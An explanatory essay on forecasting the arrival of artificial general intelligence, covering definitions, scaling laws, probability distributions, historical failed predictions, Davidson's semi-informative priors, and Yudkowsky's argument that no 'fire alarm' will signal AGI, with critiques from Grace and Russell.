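# Can the arrival of artificial general intelligence be estimated? Forecasts, refusals and what they imply

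## What an AGI timeline is and what it takes to estimate one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at or above human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. An AGI timeline is a person's estimate of when such a system will arrive. Careful forecasters express it as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each future year. These estimates are useful to governments, companies and research funders because someone who expects AGI in three years will plan differently from someone who expects it in sixty.

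Experts disagree about whether anyone can estimate when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Some base their estimates on trends in machine learning, surveys of researchers or the history of other technologies. Others hold that naming a year is guessing, because nobody knows how much work remains. Much of the disagreement depends on what event the estimate is about and which quantities it requires.

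### AGI, HLMI and transformative AI

The term "human level" does not specify which human. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It takes ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, weights each at 10%, and scores AI systems on the kind of tests psychologists give to people. A score of 100% would be AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with a zero for storing new long-term memories. According to the paper, the score does not directly predict automation or how widely AI will spread through the economy.

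Surveys of researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is defined by comparing machines with human workers. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom required only a machine that could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Katja Grace and colleagues deliberately set a harder test in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The latest version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), defines HLMI as achieved once unaided machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This definition covers cost and, read literally, physical work, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave out. Respondents were also told to "Think feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI could exist before any firm had bought it. Wording changes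 this large can shift researchers' answers by decades.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought any AGI would probably qualify. But transformative AI would not have to be AGI. A system that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology enough to count, while lacking most human abilities. An AGI might also transform very little for years if it cost too much to run or if regulators kept it out of most workplaces.

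These differences now matter in practice. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. In February, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) had argued that AI had already passed the threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see where it is and plan for it, but hikers at its edge cannot agree on whether they are inside. On this view, the term is useful for planning from a distance but becomes less useful for labelling particular models as AGI gets closer,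 so each forecast needs to be read alongside its own definition.

### How much is left, how fast it goes, and when anyone notices

Suppose the definition is fixed. There remains some amount of difficulty: the computation, data, research effort and new insight that AGI still requires. Call it $D$, and call the rate at which the field gets through it $r$. The time to arrival is then

$$T = \frac{D}{r}.$$

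People often misapply this simple formula, usually by treating evidence about one term as if it settled the date. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that the training compute of the largest models, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, has grown about fivefold a year. That is good evidence about a rate, but estimating a date also requires estimating how much compute would be enough and judging whether anything besides compute is missing. Similarly, an argument that some hard problem remains unsolved shows that $D$ is above zero, but a field with enough money and people might still solve that problem in two years.

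The rate of progress can also change along the way, which is especially plausible in AI research because its product can do some of the work. In a hypothetical case where twenty years of work remain at today's pace, AGI is twenty years off if the pace never changes. But if every five years' worth of progress yields tools that double the pace, the first block of work takes five years, the next two and a half, then one and a quarter, then a little over seven months, for a total of about 9.4 years. Doubling the remaining work to forty years at today's pace would then add only about seven more months.

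So under strong feedback, an enormous error about difficulty barely changes the date. But this depends entirely on the assumption of doubling. If each block speeds up research by only 10%, the original twenty years shrink to about seventeen, and doubling the difficulty adds twelve years. Two people can therefore agree on what current systems lack and still give estimates decades apart, because they disagree about how much those systems will help to supply it. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, wrote that there was minimal empirical understanding of such feedback loops.

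The arrival of AGI is also a different event from its consequences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its widespread use and from its measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), but hospitals often take three to five years to adopt a diagnostic system that already matches doctors in research settings. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on employment before 2045 can therefore both be right.

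### What scaling laws predict

Developers build current models in two main stages. In pre-training, a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights) processes billions or trillions of examples, typically by predicting the next fragment of a text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its prediction errors. In post-training, developers refine the model on selected examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. According to Bengio and colleagues, earlier gains came largely from bigger pre-training runs, but the gains of 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computation when they are used.

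A scaling law relates the size of a pre-training run to the error that remains at the end of it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most common form:

$$L(p,d) = \epsilon + \frac{\zeta}{p^{\iota}} + \frac{\eta}{d^{\kappa}}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the average prediction error; $p$ is the number of weights and $d$ the amount of data. $\epsilon$ is the loss that remains however large $p$ and $d$ become, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to completed runs. As $p$ and $d$ grow, the two fractions shrink at a rate researchers can extrapolate, and the pattern has held while models grew about a millionfold. The formula does not predict which abilities will appear. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 test tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, improved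 smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse, reversed direction or jumped suddenly. Sudden jumps are the worst case for a forecaster. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that smaller models all perform about the same before a jump, so they give no warning of it.

Models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even when nobody could have listed those abilities beforehand. But to estimate when AGI will arrive, a forecaster has to know the loss $L$ at which it appears, and scaling laws don't give that value or guarantee that it exists. They help a good deal in estimating $r$ in the earlier formula, but rather little in estimating $D$.

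### A timeline is a distribution

Because neither term is known exactly, an estimate of $T$ should spread over many years. Suppose twenty years of work remain at the pace we expect, but the true pace could be twice or half that. AGI would then arrive ten years sooner in the fast case or twenty years later in the slow case. It also cannot arrive earlier than now, but there is no limit on how late it could arrive. Both facts give the distribution a long tail of late dates, or a right skew.

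An invented forecaster at the end of 2026 might hold the following view.

| Period | Chance in each year | Total chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2% | 2% |
| 2028 | 4% | 6% |
| 2029 | 6% | 12% |
| 2030–2034 | 4% | 32% |
| 2035–2043 | 2% | 50% |
| 2044–2073 | 1% | 80% |
| 2074–2093 | 0.5% | 90% |
| Later or never | – | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2029. The median, the date AGI is equally likely to arrive before or after, is the end of 2043, fourteen years later. The 80% interval, which leaves a 10% probability on either side, runs from 2029 to 2093. A journalist who asks for the most likely year will print "2029", even though the forecaster thinks there is an 88% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

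If 2029 ends without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the 12% probability they gave to those three years no longer applies, and the remaining probabilities scale up to total 100%. The new median is the end of 2049. That is six years later than the old one, after only three years, though the forecaster has not changed their mind about anything. Consistent reasoning from a skewed distribution therefore produces some slippage, which matters when judging real forecasters whose dates slip.

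Real timelines have this shape. The Forethought essay reproduces one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In early 2026, its mode was 2028, although the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord objects that the usual summary of such a view, "four years", would lead almost everyone to hear "between three and five".

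### Checking a forecast of something that has never happened

People's probabilities are usually judged by their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, but AGI, on any definition that sets a single threshold, arrives at most once, and until it does nobody has a record of predicting it. The combined forecasts of users on the forecasting site Metaculus are well calibrated on questions that have resolved, but Sarma and colleagues caution that skill on short-term questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

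A missed date still provides a little evidence, though not a track record. The invented forecaster above gives an 88% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2029. If a rival gives a 90% chance that it will, leaving 10% that it won't, and it doesn't arrive, the result favours the first forecaster by almost nine to one. Missed dates can therefore count heavily against confident forecasts of early arrival, but they do much less to distinguish between forecasters who expected AGI later.

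Another substitute for a track record is a reference class, a set of past cases treated as comparable and used to calculate a base rate. Grace and colleagues list this among the "noisy methods" that forecasters have to combine because no established method exists. The difficulty is choosing the class. Karnofsky observes that the world has had two transitions on the scale he has in mind in roughly 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. Two in 10,000 years gives a probability of about 0.4% for any twenty-year period, while one in 300 gives between 6% and 7%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than fifteen, and the historical record provides no basis for choosing when to start counting.

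### The possible answers

Some forecasts of AGI's arrival give a date. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he wrote that comparable systems would almost certainly come no later than 2030. Such a forecast commits its author to a view of both how hard AGI is to build and how fast progress will be. It is also easy to check, which is useful in a field with so few outcomes to learn from.

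A forecaster who gives a wide distribution commits to less. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from three to 100 years. His main argument is that well-informed people still disagree after seeing each other's evidence, so a narrow range would require being nearly certain that most of them are wrong. This seems right, but it assumes that their views together cover the truth. If most of them rely on the same few trends, even a very wide mixture of their views could be wrong in a direction none of them considered. A distribution that wide is also nearly impossible to refute within a working lifetime.

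A forecaster can give only a lower bound on the probability that AGI arrives by some date. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that very high uncertainty was the only defensible position, and that he had seen no data or arguments that justified confidence about dates. He still put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, a view he called moderately robust, and was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. He did not need a median because he was deciding whether the subject deserved a large share of a foundation's attention, and a lower bound was enough for that.

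The remaining answer is that no number is justified, either because "AGI" doesn't refer to a coherent threshold or because nothing we can observe is evidence about the size of $D$. Anyone who takes this view has to give up the wide distribution and the bound as well as the date. They also have to give up "not for decades", which is as much a claim about the remaining difficulty as "by 2030".

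## Seventy years of missed dates, and a forecast made from the misses alone

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the field began at a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. The early dates passed without it, and people who distrust today's timelines often cite that record. Most of them cite the same few quotations. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts for Open Philanthropy, and some of the famous predictions look different in context.

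### What the early forecasters thought was left

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, told an audience in 1957 that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which in fact took forty. His best-known prediction, usually dated to 1965 but dated by Muehlhauser to 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep many jobs, including manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services, because machines would have less of an advantage there. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level AI. That seems a little generous, because comparative advantage can leave people with work even when machines could do all of it. The context therefore softens Simon's economic prediction more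 than his technical one, which failed.

Many of Simon's colleagues thought chess contained the principles behind all intelligent behaviour, so once a program had mastered it, they would only have to apply those principles elsewhere. They knew they didn't understand how people think, but most expected to understand it within a few years.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1962 that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected that getting from the lizard to a human baby would cost many times more, and getting from the baby to Newton only a small percentage on top. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978 and cost about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that the twentieth century would see an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual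 activity. By 1970 his date was 1994, plus or minus ten years. Good gave margins of error, which few people did, but they were still too narrow.

In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He pointed to programs that played games, solved abstract mathematical problems and handled some ordinary language, which he took as the beginnings of a general advance. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him making a much bolder prediction, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but Minsky denied saying it. The journalist, Brad Darrach, also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and one researcher he interviewed accused him of making up quotations. The *Life* quotation is too doubtful to count, though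 the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, still lists it among Minsky's failures.

The same website quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who was confident in 1988 that the exponential growth of computing would bring "humanlike abilities by around 2010". According to Muehlhauser, Moravec made his forecasts by extending the trend in computer power until it reached his estimate of the power of the human brain. This method treated hardware as the remaining difficulty. The hardware kept improving, but in 2010 nobody knew how to make it do what a brain does.

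These men did not speak for the whole field. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27% said within twenty years, 32% said in twenty to fifty years, and 42% said later. Predictions of human-level AI were also rare in the 1970s and 1980s. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three from 1971 to 1992. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that captured specialists' knowledge of one narrow subject. AI researchers themselves coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn each other against overselling these systems.

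Some sceptics of the time also did well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI methods in a 1965 report for RAND. Muehlhauser expected to find the report poor but judged it largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer whose individual components have no simple, describable function, which is a fair description of a modern neural network. In 1963 he added that he expected nothing spectacular from simulated nerve nets for a decade or two. Dreyfus and Shannon were judging particular methods that they could examine, and they didn't need a date for human-level AI to do so.

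### Ninety-five predictions in a spreadsheet

A handful of quotations is a poor sample, so Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to study the whole record in *How We're Predicting AI*. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had gathered from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong turned each into a single year, using the year to which the predictor gave a 50% probability, or the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. This makes the predictions comparable but can exaggerate the differences between them. It places "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers may have meant much the same thing.

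The paper sorts the 95 predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. Among the experts, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 39% of the non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing, and that current predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. They had expected this because people develop good judgement on tasks with quick feedback, and AGI forecasters get none.

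The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet has no column for who was an expert. It does have a column for how each person arrived at the prediction, and 62 predictions are labelled "expert authority" there. That label seems to cover experts who gave no reasons as well as non-experts who relied on experts, while experts who did give reasons were counted among the "non-experts". Good, Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding rested on an error, and MIRI's *Revisions* page records a warning added to the paper in 2017.

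Armstrong regrouped the data by profession and found that 54% of predictions by researchers who work specifically on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. Half of that last group's predictions were more than 75 years out. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version that removes duplicates and cuts the 95 predictions to 65, has a median of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, counting only predictions made since 2000. Those groups contain only 13 and 16 people. The gap also doesn't show that either group knows more, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose a career in it, and bold predictions are more likely to reach print. Similar people tend to give dates about a decade later in surveys than in public statements.

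AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out a subtler problem with the comparison with failed predictions. Short predictions fail first, so the failures should look more optimistic than the full set of predictions. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AGI in ten years, another in twenty and another in thirty. By the end of 2010, all three ten-year predictions have failed, but only two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. Half of the failures are therefore ten-year predictions, even though only a third of all the predictions were. If the failures look like the full set, as Armstrong and Sotala found, the older and newer predictions probably differed.

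In the cleaned data, predictions from before and after 2000 put AGI about equally far ahead. These predictions could be consistent with each other, since someone who thinks AGI has a 3% chance of arriving in each year will always have a median about 23 years ahead until it arrives. But the pattern suggests that most forecasters learned very little from several decades of AI research about how much work remained.

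There is little support for the "Maes–Garreau law", the popular accusation that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from their own deaths. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death. The law also implies that older people should predict a shorter wait, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (r = −0.017).

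### What the misses are evidence for

The record is thinner than "seventy years" suggests. Only six predictions in the cleaned dataset date from before 1980, and all six were unusually optimistic. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of the 65 come from three groups: five early AI scientists, 18 members of a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

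Until AGI arrives, every prediction whose date has passed is a miss, whether AGI is two years away or two hundred. So no number of misses can justify the conclusion that AGI is a long way off, though they are a good reason to widen any new estimate.

Simon, Good and Minsky made the same kind of error. Each looked at existing programs, identified what seemed to be the hard part, and assumed little else stood in the way. Moravec did the same with hardware. In the terms of the previous section, they measured only the part of $D$ that they could see. Forecasters today can make the same mistake, and they get no more feedback than Simon did.

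Whether the old forecasts belong in the same reference class as today's therefore depends on how a forecaster reaches a date. Someone who sees an impressive demonstration and concludes that only details remain is reasoning as Minsky did in 1967, so his record is relevant. Modern forecasters also have decades of measurements of computing power, prediction error and test performance, which nobody had in the 1960s. Good's date moved later, while Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier over the past five years, and some forecasts for 2025 and 2026 underestimated progress. The failures of the 1960s are thus weak evidence about forecasts based on such measurements.

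Armstrong and Sotala offer a better distinction, between "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, and "insight", which needs a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind, but forecasters who rely on it have to show that no insight is missing, and many skip that step. Their example of insight was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate how long that will take. The distinction would blur if computers could produce new ideas, because some apparent insights would then depend on money and machine time, but we still wouldn't know how many such ideas AGI requires.

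### A forecast that uses only the failures

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on what he calls semi-informative priors, Tom Davidson sets aside everything known about AI systems and asks what the failures alone imply. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956. Once a year this person hears how much time, labour and computing power have gone into AI, and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI arriving by 2036.

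The textbook starting point is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and starts by assuming that every possible value of that chance is equally likely. After $n$ failures in a row, the chance of success on the next trial is $1/(n+2)$. After 64 failures, from 1957 to 2020, the rule gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But it also implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, which are unreasonably high odds for so ambitious a project.

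Davidson's remedy is to choose a more reasonable chance for the first year. His central choice is 1/300. It is as if the isolated person began with an imaginary record of 300 trials, of which one succeeded. Each real failure adds one more trial to that record, so after $n$ failures the chance in the next year is

$$\frac{1}{300+n}.$$

To get the chance over several years, first work out the chance of failing in all of them. The chance of failing next year is $(299+n)/(300+n)$, the year after that it is $(300+n)/(301+n)$, and so on. When these fractions are multiplied, nearly everything cancels. The chance of AGI within the next $m$ years is

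$$1-\frac{299+n}{299+n+m}=\frac{m}{299+n+m}.$$

At the end of 2020, with 64 failures and 16 years to go until the end of 2036, this gives 16/379, or about 4%. If AGI has still not arrived by the end of 2026, there will be 70 failures and ten years to go, which gives 10/379, or under 3%.

Seventy years of failure lower the chance of AGI in the coming year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, a fall of about a fifth. Someone who begins at 1 in 300 already expects a long wait, with a median of 299 years, so seventy years without AGI isn't very surprising. Starting the trials in 2000 instead of 1956, to exclude work before modern machine learning, raises the 2020 estimate only from 4.2% to 4.8%. These small changes are a good answer to the argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried for so long. To justify a much lower estimate, a sceptic has to have thought AGI extremely difficult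 before anyone tried.

The forecast therefore depends mostly on the starting value, which is a judgement about difficulty. Davidson drew it from several reference classes. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, in a median of 75 years, and from such cases suggests a cautious 25% chance of success in a century, which corresponds to a starting value of 1/300. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year, though he doubts that AGI resembles a conjecture. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and accepts any starting value from 1/1000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036.

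The forecast treats each year as a single try at AGI, but AGI probably requires many separate achievements. Davidson tested a version that requires 100 independent achievements, keeping the chance of success in the first century the same, and the estimate rose from 4.2% to 6.9%. Early success is very unlikely when many steps are needed, so more of the probability falls in later years, and the isolated person doesn't know how many steps remain.

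### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude unit, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also counts a trial each time the total research done so far grows by 1%. If AI research grew at 4.3% a year, the average rate for American research, the estimate would not change. He puts the growth rate at about 11%, so more trials happen each year and the central estimate rises to 8%.

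He then counts a trial for each 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. On his figures, about 4,100 trials failed between 1956 and 2020. He expects many more trials by 2036, and his central estimate rises to 15%. The table shows his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020. Each column uses a different first-year chance, and the ranges for research and computing power also reflect different assumptions about growth.

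| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson's overall estimate gives the three methods equal weight and reserves 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. The result is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. A review of several timeline models by the research group Epoch AI found that models of this type give later dates than models built on trends in AI itself. They assign a much higher probability to some unforeseen breakthrough taking centuries to arrive.

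Davidson's estimate based on computing power soon became outdated. For his overall figure, he assumed that by 2036 developers would spend up to $1 billion on one system and that each dollar would buy a hundred times more computation than in 2020. This implies about 22,000 times the computing power used for GPT-3, the largest system he considered. At the fivefold yearly growth that Bengio, Clare and colleagues report, reaching that level takes a little over six years, so the field would have completed about sixteen years' worth of his trials by the end of 2026. His rule counts them all as failures, which lowers the estimated chance of success per trial, though continued growth would also bring the next trials faster.

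The main weakness of this approach is that it ignores progress short of AGI. Its only inputs are measures of effort and the fact that AGI has not arrived, so it would have given the same estimate if AI in 2025 had been far less capable. OpenAI's score on the AGI test of Hendrycks and colleagues roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025. Over the same period, the calendar rule's estimate of the chance of AGI in the coming year fell slightly, because two more years had passed without it.

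Davidson left out this evidence on purpose. In 2021 he thought his near-term figures were too high, because the best systems were obviously far from AGI. For readers who believed that current technology ruled out AGI before 2026, he calculated a revised overall estimate of 4.6% for 2036. The omitted evidence has since come to point the other way, and the rule cannot take that change into account. He also wrote that such a method is of little use where people can measure how far they have come as a fraction of the whole, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. Its value for AGI therefore depends on whether anyone can measure progress towards AGI in this way.

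For someone who thinks they can, the number is a starting point. At the end of 2026, the calendar rule gives odds of about 37 to 1 against AGI in the next ten years. To reach even odds, a person has to believe that what AI systems have done so far is about 37 times more likely if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't.

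## Why Yudkowsky, Russell and others will not name a year

Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that anyone understands AI well enough to say when AGI will arrive. He co-founded MIRI and is best known for warning that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In a 2017 essay, "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", he argued that researchers would see much the same things around them whether AGI was two years away or fifty. Several other people who take AGI seriously also decline to give a year. Their reasons differ, and some are compatible with having a private estimate.

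### The smoke-filled room

Yudkowsky was answering a common proposal to put off AI safety research until AGI was closer. Anyone who waits needs some event as a signal to start. Yudkowsky thought no such event would come, and he used a psychology experiment to explain what it would have to do.

In 1968 Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Students who sat with two actors pretending not to care responded only 10% of the time. The experimenters also tested eight groups of three real students. If each student had responded as readily as a student alone, at least one person would have responded in about 98% of groups ($1-0.25^3$). Instead, nobody reacted or reported the smoke in five of the eight groups, even when it made them cough. Yudkowsky thinks each student tried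 to look calm while checking on the others, who were also trying to look calm.

Yudkowsky argued that smoke seeping under a door is a better sign of fire than a ringing alarm, because most alarms are false. But everybody hears the alarm and knows that everybody else hears it, so people can leave a smoky room without looking silly. An equivalent for AGI would have to be just as public and hard to argue with, and it would have to come early enough to leave time to prepare.

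### Experts who did not see it coming

Yudkowsky thinks history offers little hope of a clear sign that AGI is near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky thinks people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that they may still not see how until shortly before it is done. He does not claim that it always happens so much sooner than they predicted.

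People outside the leading project know even less. A technology arrives when the best-informed group works out the last step, so what an average researcher knows is weak evidence about the date. Fermi could see how to build his nuclear reactor three months before it ran, but Yudkowsky supposes that physicists outside the project still thought it was decades away.

AI researchers who called AGI distant often pointed to how hard their own work was. Yudkowsky replied that tools improve. He asked people on Twitter how long it takes before one graduate student can do in a week what had been the limit of the whole neural-network field, and the most common answer was five years. Yudkowsky thinks Ernest Rutherford made the same mistake in 1933, when he dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". In Yudkowsky's view, Rutherford was judging the future by the tools he had,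 which made splitting atoms laborious.

At one conference, a panel of prominent AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one answered that no robot would put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. Another said that no program would score 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to. At the time, programs scored between 50% and 60%. Within months one had reached about 70%, and a language model reached 90% in 2019, so the forecast seems to have held, but not for long.

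Yudkowsky argued that someone who can rule out AGI for decades should find it easy to list much smaller achievements that will be impossible for the next two years. He concluded that people who struggle to produce such a list have no working model of AI progress and say "decades" because it sounds sober. This test is fair for confident forecasts, including confident forecasts that AGI is close, but much less fair for wide distributions. A forecaster who spreads the probability of AGI's arrival over the next hundred years has ruled out very little, and doesn't need to know which smaller achievements will be impossible in the near term.

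### Why no milestone settles the matter

Impressive achievements are also poor signs of when AGI will arrive, because the first ones machines reach tend to be those whose difficulty people had overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers mostly learned that a machine can play chess without general intelligence. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo worried Yudkowsky more, because its methods were more general. But he could not say whether a machine's victory at Go typically comes ten years before AGI, because finding out would require observing the development of AI on many Earths.

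Leading researchers had said in print that they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it with their current tools, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI seemed really smart in conversation. Yudkowsky thought these things would happen only when AGI itself arrived. He predicted that even two years beforehand, people would not generally agree on any sign that it was coming.

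The prediction about agreement has held up well. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has now managed all of them, and no consensus followed. Huang and Brockman announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but even that did not settle whether it had. Yudkowsky was less right about conversation. Chatbots have talked sensibly for several years, and most people did not think the first ones to do so were AGI.

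### Whether anyone needs an alarm

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) agreed with about half of the essay. She accepted that people hide their fear from each other but doubted that alarms stop them from doing so. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among actors stayed in the room even though a fire alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until somebody in a vest told them to go. When a Woolworths store caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals.

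Grace suspects that real fire alarms mostly help by alerting people who haven't noticed the fire, or because an institution has already decided that everyone must leave when the bell rings. Without an alarm, one person usually asks whether anyone else can smell something, another gets up to look, and the group gradually becomes more or less worried. She thinks societies often do the same. A few biologists worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and their concern spread despite opposition from colleagues, leading to the Asilomar conference of 1975. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences backed the hypothesis that certain industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries then banned some uses of them before anyone found the hole over Antarctica in 1985.

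A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Beyond fire alarms* wrote that there is very little evidence of people coordinating well before a danger arrives, and cited the international response to Covid as a counterexample. The ozone case is a reasonable answer, though giving up a propellant for spray cans is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up advanced AI. Concern about AI has so far grown roughly as Grace described. ChatGPT made many more people pay attention to AI safety, although they did not agree on how close AGI was.

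Her objection doesn't affect Yudkowsky's claim about timing, since people can grow steadily more worried about something without learning when it will happen. But it weakens his claim that people who wait will wait forever. She also points out that people build fire alarms. Similarly, a government could decide what it will do if an AI system passes a particular test, and it could do so now, while nobody has to look frightened.

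### Breakthroughs that nobody can schedule

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, uses Rutherford for a different purpose. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) says that nobody can predict the timeline of AI because it depends on several breakthroughs whose timing is unpredictable. Rutherford made his "moonshine" remark in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The next morning in London, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about it in *The Times*, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell writes that the problem went from impossible to "essentially solved" in less than 24 hours.

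That is too strong, because Szilard had the idea of a chain reaction but no material that would sustain one. In Yudkowsky's own example, Fermi was still 90% confident six years after Szilard's walk that uranium wouldn't work, and the first atomic bomb took another six years. Anyone who knew of Szilard's idea in 1933 would have had years of warning, but few people knew of it because he kept his patent secret. The story is good evidence that nobody can predict when an insight will come, but weaker evidence that a finished technology can follow almost immediately.

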